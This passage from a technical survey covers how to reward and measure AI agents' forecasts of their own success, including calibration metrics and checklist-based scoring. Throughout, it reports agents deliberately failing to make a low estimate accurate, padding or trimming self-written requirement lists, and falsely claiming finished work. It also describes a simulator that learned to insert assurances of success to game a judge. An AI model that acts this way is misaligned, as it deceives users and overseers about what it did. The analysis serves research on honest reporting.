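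In their 2020 paper *Performative Prediction*, Juan Perdomo and colleagues introduced the term "performative" for predictions that change their own outcomes. A stable predictor is the best one for the outcomes it brings about, while an optimal predictor has the lowest error when its influence on those outcomes is also taken into account. An agent that says 0% and gives up is accurate, and so is one that says 90%, works hard and passes nine times in ten. Both estimates can be stable. If only accuracy counts, the optimal choice is to say 0% and give up.

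Researchers who study AI systems that only answer questions have tried to design forecasters with no incentive to influence events. In Stuart Armstrong's proposal for a "counterfactual oracle", a random event sometimes hides the system's answer from everyone, and the system is rewarded only when this happens, so it gains nothing from how its answers affect readers. Hiding a coding agent's estimate from people doesn't solve the problem, because the agent also does the work it is making predictions about.

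### Remedies and what they cost

The easiest precaution is to ask for the estimate only after the agent can no longer change its submission, so that a low estimate can't discourage later work in the same attempt. But the agent can still learn across many attempts that a poor submission followed by a low estimate earns a good reward. In experiments by Tan and colleagues, the models wrote their answers before their confidence, and some still learned to write "Unknown". Asking late also means that nobody gets a warning in time to stop a long, hopeless run.

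A stronger remedy is to apply the reward for an accurate estimate only to the part of the output that states the estimate. Ma and colleagues have the model write its reasoning and answer, then a marker, then its confidence. They train the reasoning and answer only for correctness, and the confidence only for accuracy. OpenAI similarly rewards a model's confession for honesty separately from its answer. Separating the rewards removes the direct incentive to fail deliberately under any scoring rule, and it restores the full reward for effort on hard tasks.

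With this separation, the model scored 41.6% on AIME 2024 and 31.4% on LiveCodeBench v5, compared with 32.8% and 26.7% with the combined reward. Ma and colleagues also tested a version of their method without the separation on the five maths sets. Accuracy fell from 60.8% to 57.3%, and the average gap between stated confidence and actual accuracy rose from 13 points to 26. The drawback of the separation is that the agent is no longer rewarded for making its work easier to judge, for example by running a test only to find out whether it succeeded. The work and the report also come from the same network, so training on the report can still change how the model does the work.

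Another option is to have the model predict the outcome of a separate attempt. One copy estimates the chance of success on a task, another copy attempts it without seeing the estimate, and the second copy's result determines the first one's reward. This applies Armstrong's idea to agents, because the estimate can't influence the attempt it is scored on. It does not help if training has taught both copies to give up on hard tasks, since an estimate of 0% would then be correct.

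Ma and colleagues have the model make eight attempts at each problem. They base the target for its confidence in each attempt partly on the group's success rate and partly on that attempt's own result. If the target used only the success rate and one attempt in eight passed, it would be 12.5% for all eight, and that target doesn't teach the model to tell the successful attempt from the rest. In their experiments, dropping the individual result widened the average gap between confidence and accuracy from 13 to 21 points. Dropping the group's success rate hardly affected that gap but lowered accuracy by 2 points.

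The paper's reward for confidence also uses the absolute distance from the target, which is not a proper scoring rule. Suppose the group and individual results count equally toward the target and p is 0.6. The target is then about 0.8 if the attempt passes and 0.3 if it fails. Because passing is more likely, the model earns the highest expected reward by stating 80% rather than 60%. The paper's theorem that separate training produces honest confidence assumes a strictly proper rule, so it doesn't cover the reward used, although the measured calibration was good.

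The last remedy is to clip low estimates at a floor, so that a prediction of certain failure earns no extra reward. The floor needed depends on the scoring rule and its weight. The conditions of Tan and colleagues hold only for estimates above 27% under the logarithmic reward with weight 1, and only for those above 25% under the Brier reward with weight 2. Clipping at those levels would leave a reviewer unable to tell a hopeless submission from one with a one-in-four chance of success.

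A low weight allows a much lower floor. Tan and colleagues chose a logarithmic weight of 0.19, for which the conditions hold above 1 in 203, and converted the model's 0-to-100 scale so that its lowest possible estimate was 1 in 202. The model was nearly as accurate as one trained only for correctness, but its confidence estimates were less useful. On BigMath, its confidence averaged 82% on easy problems, of which it got 95% right, and 62% on hard problems, of which it got 31% right. The logarithmic reward with weight 1 reduced the overestimate on hard problems from about 30 points to 6, but the model got fewer answers right.

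## Theory: scoring reports of partly finished work

Hidden tests usually reduce a task with many requirements to one result, pass or fail. *Grounded Checklist Partial Credit for Agent Skill Trajectories* (Qin, Yin and Wang, 2026) compares three runs of a sales-analysis task, all of which failed the official tests. Judging by the logs, one run met three of the nine requirements and another met five. The third met all nine, but the tests rejected the file it saved. An agent that gave each run a 5% chance of passing would have earned almost the full Brier reward, but the user wouldn't know from those forecasts which run was worth finishing.

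Tan and colleagues count every answer as either completely right or wrong, and leave partial credit to future work. The Brier rule extends easily to several requirements, but deciding what counts as a requirement and who checks it is harder.

### Three ways to report on ten requirements

Suppose a task has ten requirements, each with its own check. The agent can report the fraction it has completed, such as 60%. It can give a probability that each requirement is met, much as some models learn to attach a confidence to every sentence of a long text. It can also give a single probability that all ten checks pass, which is the ordinary success estimate.

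Two agents hand in identical work that meets six of ten requirements. One agent gives each requirement a 0.6 probability of being met. Its squared error is 0.16 on each of the six met requirements and 0.36 on each of the four unmet ones, so its mean Brier score is 0.24. The other agent states 0.9 for the requirements it has met and 0.2 for those it hasn't. Its squared errors are 0.01 and 0.04, and its mean score is 0.022.

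| | Same estimate for every requirement | Separate estimates |
|---|---|---|
| Fraction done, according to the estimates | 0.60 | 0.62 |
| Squared error of that fraction | 0 | 0.0004 |
| Mean Brier score per requirement | 0.24 | 0.022 |
| Missing requirements that a reviewer finds by checking four | 1.6 on average | 4 |

A score based only on the fraction would rank the uniform report slightly higher, even though that report gives a reviewer no reason to check one requirement before another.

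The fraction can still help someone who wants to know how much work remains, if the requirements take similar effort and the agent counts them correctly. *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (Yang, He and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that added four files to a folder of six to-do items and reported that the total had risen to 14. The probability that everything passes suits someone deciding whether to release the work without checking it. In the example, an honest agent would put that probability near zero, which rules out releasing the work but doesn't show what is missing.

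### Mean, median and the chance that everything works

An agent rarely knows exactly what fraction of its work is right. Suppose a task has ten requirements, most of which depend on a database update that has a 70% chance of running. If the update runs, nine requirements work, and if it doesn't, two work. The expected fraction of requirements that work is 0.7 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.69.

Under squared error, the expected penalty for stating x is the variance of the fraction plus (x − 0.69)². The agent can't change the variance, so its best report is the mean, 0.69.

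Under absolute error, raising x slightly lowers the penalty when the true fraction lies above x and increases it when the true fraction lies below. The agent therefore does best at the median, the point where the true fraction stops being more likely to lie above x than below it. Here the median is 0.9, so the agent would report 90% and leave out the 30% risk that almost nothing works. For a single yes-or-no outcome, the median is 0 or 1 unless the chances are exactly even, so absolute error pushes success estimates to the extremes.

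Even the mean leaves out information in this case, because the true fraction will be either 0.9 or 0.2, not 0.69. Separate probabilities for each requirement give more information, and their average always equals the expected fraction, even when the requirements depend on one another. Under the Brier rule, reporting each probability honestly still gives the best expected total score, because that total is the sum of the expected scores.

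The probabilities an agent gives for individual requirements don't determine the chance that all of them pass. Suppose each of ten requirements has a 0.9 chance of passing. If they succeed or fail independently, the chance that all ten pass is 0.9¹⁰, or about 0.35. If they always pass or fail together, it is 0.9. If exactly one always fails and the agent can't tell which, it is zero. The overall chance can't exceed the lowest single probability or fall below 1 minus the sum of the individual chances of failure. A program can reject an estimate outside those limits before running any test. Within those limits, the agent has to state the overall chance separately and receive a separate reward for it.

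Dependence between requirements also affects training. When ten requirements fail because of one broken connection, the agent is penalized ten times for one mistake, and the learning algorithm gets much less information than it would from ten independent results. *The Art of Building Verifiers for Computer Use Agents* (2026) lists such cascading errors among the common faults of automatically written grading lists.

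Scoring each requirement also changes what the agent works on. With a point for each requirement met, minus the Brier penalty, an honest agent with probability p of meeting a requirement expects p² from it, just as it does from a whole task. If it brings two requirements to 50% each, it expects 0.25 + 0.25 = 0.5, but if it spends the same time finishing one for certain and leaves the other untouched, it gets 1. Counting only the requirements met would give an expected reward of 1 either way. The accuracy term therefore favours work that divides cleanly into finished and unfinished parts, which is easier to review. But on a task with ten requirements, an agent can collect nine-tenths of the reward without touching the hardest one, even when the user needs all ten, so some of the reward must still depend on the whole task passing.

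### Where the verdict on each requirement comes from

To score these reports, a developer needs a verdict on every requirement. Several recent benchmarks produce such verdicts, although they are meant to grade agents' work, not agents' reports. *DuMateBench* (Niu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) has tasks built from real sessions on a commercial agent platform. *Claw-Eval* (Ye, Liu and colleagues, 2026) covers office services, video and documents, and consultations with a simulated user.

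| Source of the list | Tasks | Items | Items per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Niu and colleagues, automatic checks | 200 | 1,257 | 6.3 |
| Niu and colleagues, graded criteria | 197 | 2,308 | 11.7 |
| Ye and colleagues | 300 | 2,159 | 7.2 |
| Qin and colleagues | 87 | 713 | 8.2 |

For DuMateBench, a language model drafted the automatic checks and people reviewed them. The checks test, for example, whether a file exists in the right place, opens correctly and contains the required text. A task counts as complete only if all its checks pass. A second model then grades the quality of the output from 0 to 4 on each of the other criteria. These criteria were fixed before any agent ran, so nobody could fit them to a particular result. The checks make up 30% of the final score and quality makes up 70%.

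Claw-Eval uses programs to check the objective items and a model to judge the open-ended ones. The evidence comes from records the agent can't see, which cover its actions, the logs of the services it used and a snapshot of the environment afterwards. An ordinary model judge without this pipeline missed 44% of the safety violations that the pipeline caught. Claw-Eval counts a task as passed when its score exceeds 0.75, so an agent's chance of passing is not the same as its chance of meeting every requirement.

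Qin and colleagues wanted checklists for benchmarks that had only pass-or-fail tests. People wrote general rules once, and a model followed them to write each task's checklist from its instructions and official tests, without seeing any attempt. Every item had to quote the instructions word for word. A different model then read the log of each run and answered yes, no or "abstain" for each item. It could count displayed outputs and file contents as evidence, but not the agent's claims.

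That exclusion is needed for the verdicts to train honest reports, because an agent could otherwise make a false claim true by stating it persuasively. Yang and colleagues report that a model that simulated software environments learned to insert assurances of success into its simulated outputs, and its scores from a judge rose without any gain in accuracy.

The logs alone are an imperfect basis for checking a report. When Qin and colleagues compared a passing run with a failing one, the checklist score ranked the passing run higher about 69% of the time, against 62% for a judge that scored each run as a whole. A reward based on the checklist would still rely on many wrong verdicts.

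### How an agent could game the list

An agent that writes its own list of requirements after doing the work can leave out whatever it didn't do. In the ten-requirement example, an agent that lists only the six finished requirements and gives each a 0.9 probability of success improves its mean Brier score from 0.022 to 0.01 and appears to have completed everything. The list therefore has to come from the task. *The Art of Building Verifiers* gives the same advice for automatic graders, because a model that writes and applies the criteria in one step fits them to what the agent did. It also warns that models invent requirements that the task never stated, which lowers the scores of agents that did what the user asked.

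Agents make this mistake about their own tasks. An agent can accurately report that its work meets its own list of requirements and still be wrong about whether it completed the task. *Markdown Is Not a Firewall* (2026) tested four coding agents with a file of project rules. Codex CLI's pass rate fell by about a third when the file was present. Its results fell on six of the twelve projects, and on all six it stated in its messages an extra requirement it had added, that repeating an operation should have no further effect. In 11 steps, it claimed completion while fewer than half of the hidden tests passed.

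Such misreadings seem fairly uncommon. *From Faulty Claims to Incorrect Patches* (2026) found that 5.5% of coding agents' claims about what a task required were faulty, compared with 13.5% of their claims about the existing code. Two-thirds of the faulty claims about requirements applied a real requirement to too many or too few cases. An agent's own list may therefore include the right requirements but miss some of the cases they cover. Giving the agent a finished list avoids this, but it reveals much of what the hidden tests check, and ordinary users rarely write one. A developer could instead have the agent write its own list before starting, then score that list against a hidden one.

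An agent can also improve its score by padding the list with easy items. Suppose the agent that stated 0.6 throughout adds ten trivial items, such as "the settings file exists", and correctly gives each a probability of 1. Its mean Brier score halves to 0.12 and its fraction done rises from 60% to 80%. Existing lists contain many easy items without anyone trying to pad them. In DuMateBench, 38% of the automatic checks test only that something exists. All 20 combinations of agent and model scored higher on these checks than on quality, although the two scales aren't strictly comparable. One defence is to give credit only for beating the average success rate on each item, so that an item every agent passes adds nothing to the score.

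Weights account for some requirements mattering more than others. If logging in carries 55% of the weight, the other nine requirements carry 5% each, and login is among the four missing, the work is 30% complete, compared with 60% under equal weights. Any positive weights preserve the incentive to report honest probabilities, as long as the agent doesn't choose them. If it does, it can put most of the weight on requirements it is sure about. Some requirements are better treated as conditions for getting any credit. In Claw-Eval, a single action that matches any of 125 forbidden-action rules reduces the whole score to zero.

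When an item is vague, the verdict depends on the judge. *Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?* (2026) found that some judge models accept partial evidence as full completion, while others add conditions that the item doesn't mention. The mistakes of Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.7 overlapped by an average of only 16% on research tasks and 21% on coding tasks. An agent trained against one of these judges could learn to predict that judge's habits and give poor estimates under another. When the agent writes the items itself, vague wording also makes its claims harder to disprove. Yang and colleagues found a report that listed "infinite scroll" for a page that loaded more entries only when the user pressed a button. If the agent had written "improved loading", nobody could have shown it to be wrong.

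An agent may also drop a requirement without mentioning it. In one of the sessions that Yang and colleagues studied, the user wanted dropdown menus for choosing domains. The agent changed one form, saw the project build successfully and reported "All changes are in place", but separate controls for adding and editing entries on the same page still used text boxes. A developer who has the full list of requirements can discourage this by scoring every unmentioned item as if the agent had given it a fixed probability, such as 50%. Under a proper scoring rule, the agent's honest probability has at least as high an expected reward as any fixed one, so the agent can't expect to gain by leaving an item out. A blanket claim of completion can count as a prediction of 100% for every item, which in the ten-requirement example gives a mean Brier score of 0.4.

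It also matters why a requirement went unmet. In *PersonaCUABench* (Li, Cao and colleagues, 2026), simulated users rephrased 74 web tasks with 313 requirements. The study recorded whether the user raised each requirement, whether the agent acted on it and whether the result met it. In 59.9% of the cases that lost points, the agent acted on the request and got it wrong. In another 11.2%, the agent stopped because the user had asked it to, and the checker counted this as failure. At most 29% were requirements that the agent dropped or the user never mentioned. A rule against silent omissions would therefore have missed most of the losses, and only accurate probabilities on the attempted items could have revealed them.

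Finally, some requirements have no check at all. *Self-Evolving Evaluation Environments for Computer-Use Agents* (2026) defines requirement coverage as the share of a task's requirements that an executable check covers. Official tests covered 82.3% of the items that Qin and colleagues listed. Tests could have covered another 14.9%, and the remaining 2.8% needed judgement. The requirements without a check can include the one the user cares about most. In another session that Yang and colleagues describe, an agent merged some changes, passed 225 tests and reported "Done", but it had pushed the result to the wrong place. The changes reached the user's pull request only after the user questioned the report and the agent pushed them again.

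The checks that exist don't always reach a verdict, and benchmarks treat undecided items differently. Suppose the evidence shows that an agent met six requirements and missed two, and is inconclusive on the last two. DuMateBench's quality score gives no credit for criteria the judge can't assess, so the agent would score 6 out of 10. Qin and colleagues leave undecided items out, so it would score 6 out of 8. Leaving them out is fairer to good work that left no evidence, but in training it would reward an agent for hiding evidence of its failures. Giving them no credit encourages agents to leave evidence, but it also teaches them to state low probabilities for work they believe is right.

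For requirements that only a person can judge, random audits would preserve the incentive to report honestly. If a person checks one in ten of these requirements and the agent can't predict which, it still does best by stating an honest probability for all of them. Multiplying the audited scores by ten gives these requirements their full weight on average but makes the reward noisier.

### How agents' accounts compare with the record

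No study appears to have asked agents for a checklist of requirements and compared every entry and omission with verified results. *Correct Is Not Governed* (2026) compares claimed and verified completion for six obligations in an invented vendor-approval case. However, the researchers supplied the claims, including one that lacked the required evidence, to test a supervising program, so the case doesn't show how often agents misreport.

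In the closest match, the items are files. Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, asked twelve models to review collections of documents or code and compared their reports with the files they had opened. A file counted as opened if the agent saw even one line unique to it. In 67.9% of the 1,140 runs, the agent left at least one file unopened. The agent explicitly claimed a complete review in 52.8% of these runs, didn't mention the gap in 27.5% and admitted it in 19.6%.

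The researchers had also planted defects in the files. Agents that falsely claimed a complete review missed 58% of them, compared with 32% for agents that opened every file. Agents that admitted a gap missed even more, 77%, but their readers knew the review was incomplete. These rates come from five scenarios that the researchers designed to require thorough reading, after simpler collections failed to produce the behaviour reliably. Each agent also made a single claim about its whole review, so the rates don't show how accurately an agent would mark each file.

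Yang and colleagues checked each claim in 435 reports from real coding sessions against records of the work and found at least one false or unsupported claim in 37% of the reports. In a separate collection of 339 claims from reports that users had challenged and agents had then corrected, the most common fault (110 cases) was declaring something complete when part of it was missing. This method checks only the claims agents made, so it misses requirements that a report doesn't mention.

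Admissions of unfinished work seem more reliable than claims of completion. *AgentSWE* (2026), a benchmark in which coding agents build or improve other agents, compared the builders' final reports with their recorded actions and the feedback they had received. The records contradicted nine of the reports that claimed completion and none of the 21 that admitted partial completion or failure. That sample is small, however. If one admission in ten were false, a set of 21 would still contain no false ones about 11% of the time.

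## How the accuracy of success claims is measured

Suppose two forecasters estimate the chance that each of 100 submissions will pass, and 30 pass. The constant forecaster says 30% every time. The inflated forecaster says 90% for each submission that passes and 60% for each one that fails. The constant forecaster scores better on calibration, but only the inflated forecaster's estimates help a reviewer decide which submissions to check.

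| Measure | Constant | Inflated | Inflated, after recalibration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected calibration error | 0 | 0.45 | 0 |
| Overconfidence | 0 | 0.39 | 0 |
| Brier score | 0.21 | 0.255 | 0 |
| AUROC | 0.5 | 1 | 1 |
| Failures among the top-rated half | 70% | 40% | 40% |

### Calibration error and overconfidence

To compute the expected calibration error (ECE), a researcher sorts the estimates into bins, such as 0–10% and 10–20%. Each bin has a gap between its average estimate and the share of its submissions that passed. The ECE is the average gap, weighted by the number of submissions in each bin:

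ECE = Σ (nₖ/N) × |average estimate in bin k − pass rate in bin k|

The inflated forecaster gave 30 submissions a 90% chance of passing, and all of them passed. It gave the other 70 a 60% chance, and all of them failed. Its expected calibration error (ECE) is 0.3 × 0.1 + 0.7 × 0.6 = 0.45.

*Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026) points out that a model can push the ECE towards zero by always stating its overall accuracy as its confidence. Real predictors can have a low ECE for much the same reason. In *Do Agents Know When They Succeed?*, Mammen, Joswin and Medicherla (2026) predicted the success of small coding agents from signals that the models produce as they work. For DeepSeek-Coder on shell tasks, a predictor based on word probabilities had an ECE of 0.006, but it rated a successful run above a failed one only 48% of the time. A predictor based on changes in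 the model's internal state had a worse ECE of 0.093, but it rated the successful run higher 73% of the time.

Overconfidence is the average estimate minus the base rate. For the inflated forecaster it is 0.69 − 0.30 = 0.39, slightly below the ECE because underestimates on good work offset some of the overestimates on bad work. Such errors can cancel completely. A forecaster that gives 0% to every success and 43% to every failure has an average estimate of 30%, so its overconfidence is zero even though it ranks every failure above every success.

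If every bin errs in the same direction, the ECE and overconfidence are equal. When Kaddour and colleagues asked agents for estimates before any work began, both measures were 0.35 for GPT-5.2-Codex and 0.77 for Gemini 3 Pro.

### The Brier score and its three parts

In 1973 the meteorologist Allan Murphy split the Brier score, averaged over all submissions, into three parts:

Brier score = reliability − resolution + uncertainty

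Reliability and resolution are computed by grouping submissions that received the same estimate. Reliability is the squared gap between a group's estimate and its pass rate, averaged over all submissions, so lower is better. Resolution is the squared gap between a group's pass rate and the overall base rate, averaged the same way, so higher is better. Uncertainty is b(1 − b), where b is the base rate, and the forecaster has no influence on it.

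For the constant forecaster, the sum is 0 − 0 + 0.21. For the inflated forecaster, it is 0.255 − 0.21 + 0.21. The inflated forecaster has the highest possible resolution, so its whole score comes from poor reliability, which is easy to fix. A developer who sees that past submissions rated 90% always passed and those rated 60% never did can replace the two ratings with 100% and 0%, which lowers the Brier score to 0. The same procedure can't help the constant forecaster, because every submission would still have the same estimate.

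Platt scaling, a common way to recalibrate estimates, fits an S-shaped curve with two adjustable numbers to past estimates and outcomes. Kaddour and colleagues used it to examine a prompt that told reviewing agents to look for bugs. With GPT-5.2-Codex, the prompt lowered the expected calibration error (ECE) from 0.42 to 0.30, but it reduced the estimates almost uniformly, by 11 points on patches that passed and 12 on patches that failed. Platt scaling of the ordinary estimates, without the new prompt, lowered the ECE to 0.01. Neither the prompt nor the scaling helped the reviewers tell good patches from bad ones. Recalibrating with a rising curve can't do that, because it keeps the estimates in the same order.

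*The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) explains that every strictly proper scoring rule can be split in a similar way, into one part that measures calibration and another that measures how well the estimates sort the cases. If a study publishes only the total, readers can't tell whether recalibration would fix a fault in the estimates.

### AUROC and the risk-coverage curve

AUROC, short for "area under the receiver operating characteristic curve", is the discrimination measure on which the GPT-5.2-Codex reviewers scored 0.58. Ties count as half:

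AUROC = (pairs with the success rated higher + ½ × tied pairs) / all success–failure pairs

The 30 successes and 70 failures form 2,100 pairs. The inflated forecaster orders all of them correctly and scores 1, while the constant forecaster ties on all of them and scores 0.5.

AUROC depends only on the order of the estimates, so it doesn't show whether tasks given a 90% chance of success actually succeed 90% of the time. It can also exceed chance when a model gives nearly the same estimate every time. *Verbal Confidence Saturation in 3-9B Open-Weight Instruction-Tuned LLMs* (2026) reports AUROCs between 0.53 and 0.68 for small models that gave the top confidence rating in 87% to 97% of their answers. A reviewer would learn something about the few answers with lower ratings but couldn't use the ratings to rank the others.

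The risk-coverage curve comes closer to what a reviewer needs. The reviewer sorts the submissions from highest to lowest estimate and accepts the top part without checking. Coverage is the share accepted, and risk is the failure rate among them. For the inflated forecaster, risk is zero up to 30% coverage, 40% at half coverage and 70% at full coverage. For the constant forecaster, it is 70% throughout. Every curve ends at the overall failure rate, so only the earlier part depends on the estimates.

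The left end of the curve is calculated from few cases, so it is imprecise. Hathidara tested an untrained agent in the simulated household and found that, among the 10% of early steps with the highest confidence, 49% belonged to successful attempts (95% interval 32% to 68%), compared with 20% of all early steps.

### Two error rates for yes-or-no claims

Many agents only say that the work is done. A false claim of success then counts towards two error rates: the share of failures that the agent claimed as successes and the share of success claims that are false.

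Advani (2026), in *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure*, examined 9,876 runs of simulated customer service, of which 1,730 failed. In 616 of the failed runs, or 36%, the closing message said that the task was done. If all 8,146 successful runs also ended with such a message, 616 of 8,762 claims, or 7%, were false. That share would be higher if some successful runs ended without a claim. A developer can use the 36% to see how often the agent reports a failure as a success, but a customer who has just read "your refund has been processed" needs the share of claims that are false, which is at least 7%.

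The share of success claims that are false depends on the agent's base rate of success as well as on how often it claims success after failing. Suppose an agent always claims success when it succeeds and also claims it in 10% of its failures. If it completes 90% of its tasks, about 1% of its claims are false. If it completes 10% of its tasks, about 47% of its claims are false.

The choice of denominator can also change which agent looks worse. In the file reviews of Smyth and colleagues, Claude Fable 5 falsely claimed a complete review in 39 of its 53 incomplete reviews (74%), and Gemini 3.1 Pro did so in 22 of 40 (55%). But Gemini did not open every file in any of its reviews, so all its claims of a complete review were false. Fable 5 completed 47 reviews, and if it said so each time, 45% of its claims were false.

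An agent that always claims success does so on 100% of its failures, regardless of what it knows about its work. Advani found two agent designs like this in AppWorld, a set of tasks in simulated phone apps, and excluded them. An agent that always reports failure never falsely claims success, so a study should also report how often an agent reports failure on work that succeeded.

### Easy tasks, position and insight

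Having an agent state its confidence at every step creates another problem, because each step is labeled a success or failure by how the whole attempt ends. In Hathidara's household experiments, confidence on a step may be higher in successful attempts because the task is easy, because of where the step falls in the attempt, or because the agent can tell that this attempt is going well. Only the last would help someone choose between two attempts at the same task.

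A step's position helps predict whether an attempt succeeded, because a successful attempt ends when the agent reaches the goal, while a failed one can run to the 30-step limit. Most late steps therefore belong to failures. Hathidara's control is a formula that uses only the step number and rates earlier steps higher. Over all steps, the formula had an AUROC of 0.82, compared with 0.74 for the stated confidence of an untrained Qwen2.5-7B agent. It did no better than chance on the first three steps, so Hathidara reports results for those steps separately.

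The protocol applies AUROC in four ways, each with different pairs of estimates. The last column shows the untrained agent's score over all steps.

| Measure | What it compares | What can raise it | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pooled | Any step of a successful attempt with any step of a failed one | Easy tasks, position, insight | 0.74 |
| Between-task | The same, after replacing each estimate with the average for its task | Easy tasks | 0.88 |
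| Within-task | Steps of successful and failed attempts at the same task | Position, insight | 0.65 |
| Depth-matched | Steps with the same number in successful and failed attempts at the same task | Insight | 0.63 |

For the within-task measure, Hathidara computes an AUROC for each task that has both successful and failed attempts, then averages them. The depth-matched measure does the same for each combination of task and step number that has both outcomes. The step-number formula scored 0.75 on the within-task measure, higher than the agent, so even comparisons within one task can mislead if they don't control for step number. The untrained agent's depth-matched score of 0.63 suggests that it had some insight into individual attempts, though much less than its between-task score of 0.88 might imply.

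*Certainty Is Not Just Correctness* (2026) gives an example of the same problem. A model answers one question ten times and gets nine right, always with a confidence score of one. It answers another question ten times and gets one right, always with a score of zero. The AUROC over all twenty answers is 0.9, but it is 0.5 within each question, so the score can't help anyone pick the right answer to either question.

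The pooled figure is in fact a weighted average:

pooled = λ × within-task + (1 − λ) × across tasks

λ is the share of success–failure pairs that come from the same task. *It's the Problem, Not the Path* (2026) derives this formula and points out that λ is zero when a study makes only one attempt per task. Such a study can't show insight into a particular attempt, however high its AUROC. The review experiments of Kaddour and colleagues have this design, with one patch per model for each task. So do Hathidara's recorded shopping runs. In one of those, a trained model's confidence scored 0.85, and a predictor that used only step number and output length scored 0.80. The confidence still scored 0.81 after Hathidara removed what step number and output length could explain, but differences in task difficulty could still explain that score.

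*Confidence Comes from Experience* (2026) partly controls for task difficulty without repeated attempts. It rates each task by how many of three other models solved it, then compares only tasks with the same rating. Across nine benchmarks, stated confidence still had an average AUROC of 0.74. Differences in difficulty may still explain part of that result, because the four ratings are coarse and capture only difficulty that the models share.

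### Small samples and repeated steps

With 100 tasks, discrimination is hard to measure. The GPT-5.2-Codex reviewers' AUROC of 0.58 has a 95% interval from 0.46 to 0.70, which includes the chance level of 0.5. Halving the width of that interval would take about 400 tasks. *Decision and System One models in rheumatology* (2026), a study of medical questions, sets a minimum of five successes and five failures for reporting AUROC, but with only five of each, an uninformative forecaster's AUROC typically lands about 0.19 away from 0.5.

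Within-task measures use even less of the data, because they need tasks where an agent has both succeeded and failed. Only 20 of Hathidara's 128 test tasks met this condition for the untrained agent. Comparing agents before and after training requires tasks that meet it for both, and between 7 and 13 did.

Step-by-step estimates can make a sample look larger than it is. Ten attempts of 30 steps produce 300 estimates but only ten outcomes. If the agent's estimates hardly change during an attempt, treating the steps as independent makes the confidence interval about five times too narrow. The usual solution is to resample whole tasks. A program draws tasks at random, allowing repeats, and recomputes the measure. It does this thousands of times and reports the range of the results. Hathidara resamples whole tasks for the live experiments but single steps for the recorded runs, and acknowledges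 that the intervals for the recorded runs are too narrow.

Hathidara also reports about a hundred comparisons between trained and untrained agents. Even if training had no effect, about five of the 95% intervals would be expected to exclude zero. Hathidara guarded against selecting such chance results by naming the main measure in advance, which was the within-task AUROC over the first three steps.

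### The number of bins

Random variation inflates the ECE, because the pass rate in a bin with few submissions rarely matches the bin's average estimate exactly. If a perfectly calibrated agent's 100 estimates are spread evenly over ten bins, its measured ECE averages about 0.10. The average falls to about 0.07 with five bins, and to about 0.03 with ten bins and 1,000 tasks. An agent that scores 0.10 on 100 tasks may therefore be perfectly calibrated.

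Roelofs, Cain and colleagues (2020), in *Mitigating Bias in Calibration Error Estimation*, simulated perfectly calibrated image classifiers and found that the usual way of estimating calibration error, with 15 bins of equal width, gave large estimates on samples of 200. The bias was worst for perfectly calibrated models. Bins with equal numbers of cases gave less biased estimates.

Using fewer bins reduces the noise but hides errors that cancel within a bin. With only one bin, the ECE is the absolute difference between average confidence and the success rate. *Information-theoretic Generalization Analysis for Expected Calibration Error* (2024) shows that the best number of bins grows with the cube root of the sample size, so it only about doubles when there are ten times as many tasks.

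### Missing and malformed estimates

Models don't always give a readable confidence number, and how often they fail to do so can depend on whether their answer is correct. In *Verbal Confidence Saturation*, unreadable responses made up 18.8% of the correct trials and 10.1% of the incorrect ones, so dropping them would make the model look less accurate than it was. Ignoring refusals can have the opposite effect, making a model that refuses hard questions look better calibrated. *ConfidenceBench* (2026), which uses four-choice questions, therefore replaces each refusal with a random answer at 25% confidence.

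Hathidara scores a missing estimate as 50%, which explains much of the untrained model's chance-level result on recorded shopping runs. The model wrote a readable estimate in only 8% of samples, so most comparisons were ties. In the household runs, the untrained model's AUROC was 0.52 under this rule but 0.61 when Hathidara counted only the steps with a readable estimate. Part of any improvement after training may therefore come from the model learning to write a readable estimate. *What Single-Prompt Accuracy Misses* (2026) treats the share of readable estimates as a separate measure and excludes conditions where it falls below 80%.

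### When the base rate changes

Suppose the two forecasters move to easier work, where 60 of 100 submissions pass, and forecast the same way as before. The inflated forecaster's Brier score improves from 0.255 to 0.15, although it is no better at judging submissions. The constant forecaster still predicts 30%, so its score worsens from 0.21 to 0.33, and it now ranks below the inflated forecaster.

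In the study by Mammen and colleagues, the word-probability predictor for DeepSeek-Coder had Brier scores of 0.175 on shell tasks, 0.230 on Python tasks and 0.251 on database queries. Its AUROC was close to chance on all three. Always forecasting the agent's base rate on each task type (22.5%, 35.6% and 50%) would score 0.174, 0.229 and 0.25. The predictor's scores differ almost entirely because the tasks differ in difficulty.

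It therefore helps to state the Brier score relative to that constant forecast, as the skill score 1 − Brier/(b(1 − b)). This is 1 for perfect forecasts, 0 for always stating the base rate and negative for anything worse. On the original 100 tasks, the inflated forecaster scores −0.21. For step-level estimates, b must be the share of steps in successful attempts, not the share of attempts that succeed. Hathidara's untrained agent succeeded in 20% of its attempts, but those attempts contained only 5.7% of its steps because failed attempts were longer. Its Brier score was 0.250, while stating 5.7% at every step would score 0.054. A trained agent has to score below 0.054 to show that it has learned more than the base rate.

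AUROC doesn't change with the base rate as long as the successes and failures stay similar, but the correction needed to recalibrate an agent's estimates does. Suppose an agent gives an 80% chance of success to 60% of the submissions that pass and 20% of those that fail. If 30% of its submissions pass overall, those given an 80% estimate have a 56% chance of passing. If 60% pass overall, they have an 82% chance. A correction learned on the harder tasks would therefore greatly underestimate the agent's chance of success on the easier ones.

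### What a study should report

A study of success estimates needs at least these figures:

- The number of tasks, the number of attempts at each and the base rate. Readers can't interpret a Brier score or a failure rate without them.
- The share of submissions without a readable estimate, separately for successes and failures, and the rule for scoring them.
- The average estimate next to the base rate. This shows the direction of the error and needs no bins. The ECE is worth adding when there are several hundred tasks, along with the number and type of bins.
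- The Brier score and the skill score, which include both calibration and discrimination and are hard to game with a constant forecast.
- The pooled AUROC and, where there are several attempts per task, the within-task AUROC with the number of tasks behind it. If the agent gives an estimate at each step, the depth-matched version should replace the plain within-task one.
- The failure rate at a few levels of coverage, since this is the closest figure to what a reviewer would experience.
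- For yes-or-no claims, all four counts: successes and failures, each with and without a claim of success. Either error rate follows from them.
- Intervals from resampling whole tasks.

Publishing the raw list of tasks, attempts, estimates and outcomes would let other researchers compute any of these measures and test different bins or a different rule for missing answers.

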